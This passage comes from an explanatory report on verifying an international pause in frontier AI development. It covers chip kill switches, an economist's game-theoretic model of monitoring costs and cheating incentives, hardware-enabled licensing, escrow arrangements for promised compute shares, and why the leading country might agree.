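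A kill switch would also let a government threaten to cripple its rival, or do so after a false alarm. Both countries would face that danger, which might restrain them, but they would need to be very sure of their evidence. Friedman adds that they would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and the original declarations, and trust each other not to use inspections to spy.

### How long could a pause last?

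The economist Li Gan has modelled the problem. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagines a leader and a follower six months behind it who agree to stop making their AI more capable for 36 months while they continue safety research. Each country's payoff depends on what both do:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival never responds | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
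| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it resumes its own research and both countries race. Write *p* for the chance of that. A cheat then expects:

1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*)

Once *p* reaches 32%, the payoff from cheating is no more than 2.5, the payoff from pausing. Monitoring therefore doesn't have to be very good to deter cheating. But monitoring costs money, and neither country will pay more than 1.5 for it, because that is all a country gains by pausing instead of racing.

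At the start, a cheating follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less left to learn as it gets closer. Monitoring with a 32% chance of discovering the cheating within those 12 months lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, which is better than racing.

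The time available to discover cheating shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. After two years, a cheating follower could catch up in 5.7 months, so monitors would have to work about twice as fast, at a cost of 1.80. Neither country would accept that cost. The cost would reach their limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months.

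If monitoring costs half as much, the countries cooperate through month 31.8. The model stops applying at that point because the pause would end before a country that cheated could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never cooperate.

Gan assumed these inputs and did not measure them, including the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the 12 months the follower would have in which to respond if the leader cheated. The dates illustrate how the model works and do not predict how long a real treaty would last. They also change a lot with the assumptions. If the leader needed two months to restart its research, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If the agreement also made the follower match the leader's safety research, cooperation would last until month 25.5. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so no deal would be possible at the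 basic cost.

The model also treats even a temporary loss of the lead as decisive. Under Gan's numbers, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the final stage of development first. If reaching that stage first were all that mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

A government might also want more than a 32% chance of discovering cheating. A 90% chance would require about six times as much monitoring at the start. This would cost 5.2, more than three times what the government gains from the pause. Deterrence in the model means only that a country does not gain from cheating on average, which may not reassure a country worried about its survival.

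Growth in compute limits how long a pause can last, and negotiators could slow that growth. The institute's draft lets the council cap how many AI chips factories make each year. Plan A allows the growth but calls for destroying the new chips if the deal fails. Either provision might extend a pause more cheaply than better monitoring, although chipmakers would surely resist a cap.

### Making it less profitable to cheat first

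Better chip design could make cheating less rewarding. In 2025 James Petrie and colleagues proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in which a small security processor would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case, monitor the chip's work and block anything that broke the agreed rules. The countries could update the rules later without replacing the chips.

If each chip also needed a new licence every month, signed by both governments, a country that openly left the agreement would lose the use of its chips within a month. A country that cheated secretly would have to break open the cases or find chips without them, which would slow its project.

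If this cut the payoff from successful cheating in Gan's example from 3.2 to 2.8, a 17% chance of discovery would be enough to deter cheating. The shortest catch-up time the countries could tolerate would fall from 6.9 to 3.3 months, so they would still cooperate after two years.

No country has installed such a system. Older chips would lack it unless their owners added it, and if the world's stock kept tripling every year, chips made before the system was introduced would still be a ninth of the total after two years. A government would have the locked chips in its own data centres, with plenty of time to try to break the locks.

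### When a country withholds a promised share

Both drafts mainly limit what countries may develop. A shared allocation rule can also require a holder to hand something over, and the holder can break it by doing nothing. The recipient will notice a missing delivery immediately, so detection is less of a problem than getting the holder to pay. (If the promise is a percentage of the holder's chips, the recipient also needs an honest count.)

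The institute's draft makes only a weak promise of access. Chip sales between members would be approved by default and sales to outsiders denied by default, which gives countries a reason to join. But the draft does not oblige anyone to sell, so a member that received no chips might have no breach to complain about.

Suppose a holder promises a partner 100,000 chips a year, worth $3 billion, and the partner agrees to limit its own AI programme in return. The holder could put the chips in escrow, where a neutral party would keep them until the partner met its conditions. The holder would then gain nothing by changing its mind, because it would no longer have the chips. But the chips would lose value in escrow, so the neutral party might run them in its own data centre and give the partner access from the first day. The holder could also deposit $3 billion that it would forfeit if it failed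 to deliver, but the money may not help the partner much if nobody else has chips to sell.

Under advance delivery, the holder hands over the chips before the partner has to do anything. This protects the partner but exposes the holder, because the partner can keep the chips and restart its programme. Splitting the delivery into four batches of 25,000 chips would limit either side's loss to about $750 million at a time. Splitting works for chips and cloud time but not for model weights, since one delivery gives the partner the whole model.

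Jointly controlled licences could also protect a promised share of computing power, but they would need different rules from licences that limit development. To enforce a limit, either government should be able to stop the chips by refusing to renew the licence. Under that rule, however, a supplier could cut off its partner's promised share at any time. A licence that protects a share should therefore continue automatically unless both governments agree to end it or a neutral arbiter decides to. An agreement that both limited development and protected a share could let either government stop a large training run without interrupting its partner's ordinary use.

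### Why would the leader sign?

The United States has most of the world's compute and could try to stay ahead instead of making an agreement. Anthropic argues for this in a post about 2028, and credits export controls with holding back Chinese developers. IFP wants the government to fund verification research, but also to extend the American lead. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty they propose would give up that lead, and that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign it.

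They reply that leading the race has little value if the winner cannot control what it builds. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade governments to stop, and that leaders would agree if they understood the danger. A pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so China would need to stop too.

This reply depends heavily on how dangerous governments believe a race to be, and convincing both that the danger is high is not enough to make a treaty work. Gan tested his model with different estimates of the risk. When a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, cooperation at the basic monitoring cost lasts only until month 0.1, because the countries gain too little from pausing to justify that cost. At 80%, the leader would consider a race too dangerous to restart its research even if it discovered cheating, and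 the follower knows that. Cooperation becomes possible only after six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and it ends at month 10.4.

A bigger American lead would give the United States more time to respond if China cheated, but China could gain less by pausing if it expected to lose the race anyway and to stay behind under the agreement. In the model, cooperation would end at month 2.9 if the leader could expect 60% of the control over AI after a race instead of half. China might therefore want a promised share of chips or models before it agreed to pause.

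Scher and colleagues would introduce their treaty in stages, starting with openness and confidence-building. The United States could accept those first steps without giving up its lead, and both countries would learn whether the inspections worked before they had to rely on them.
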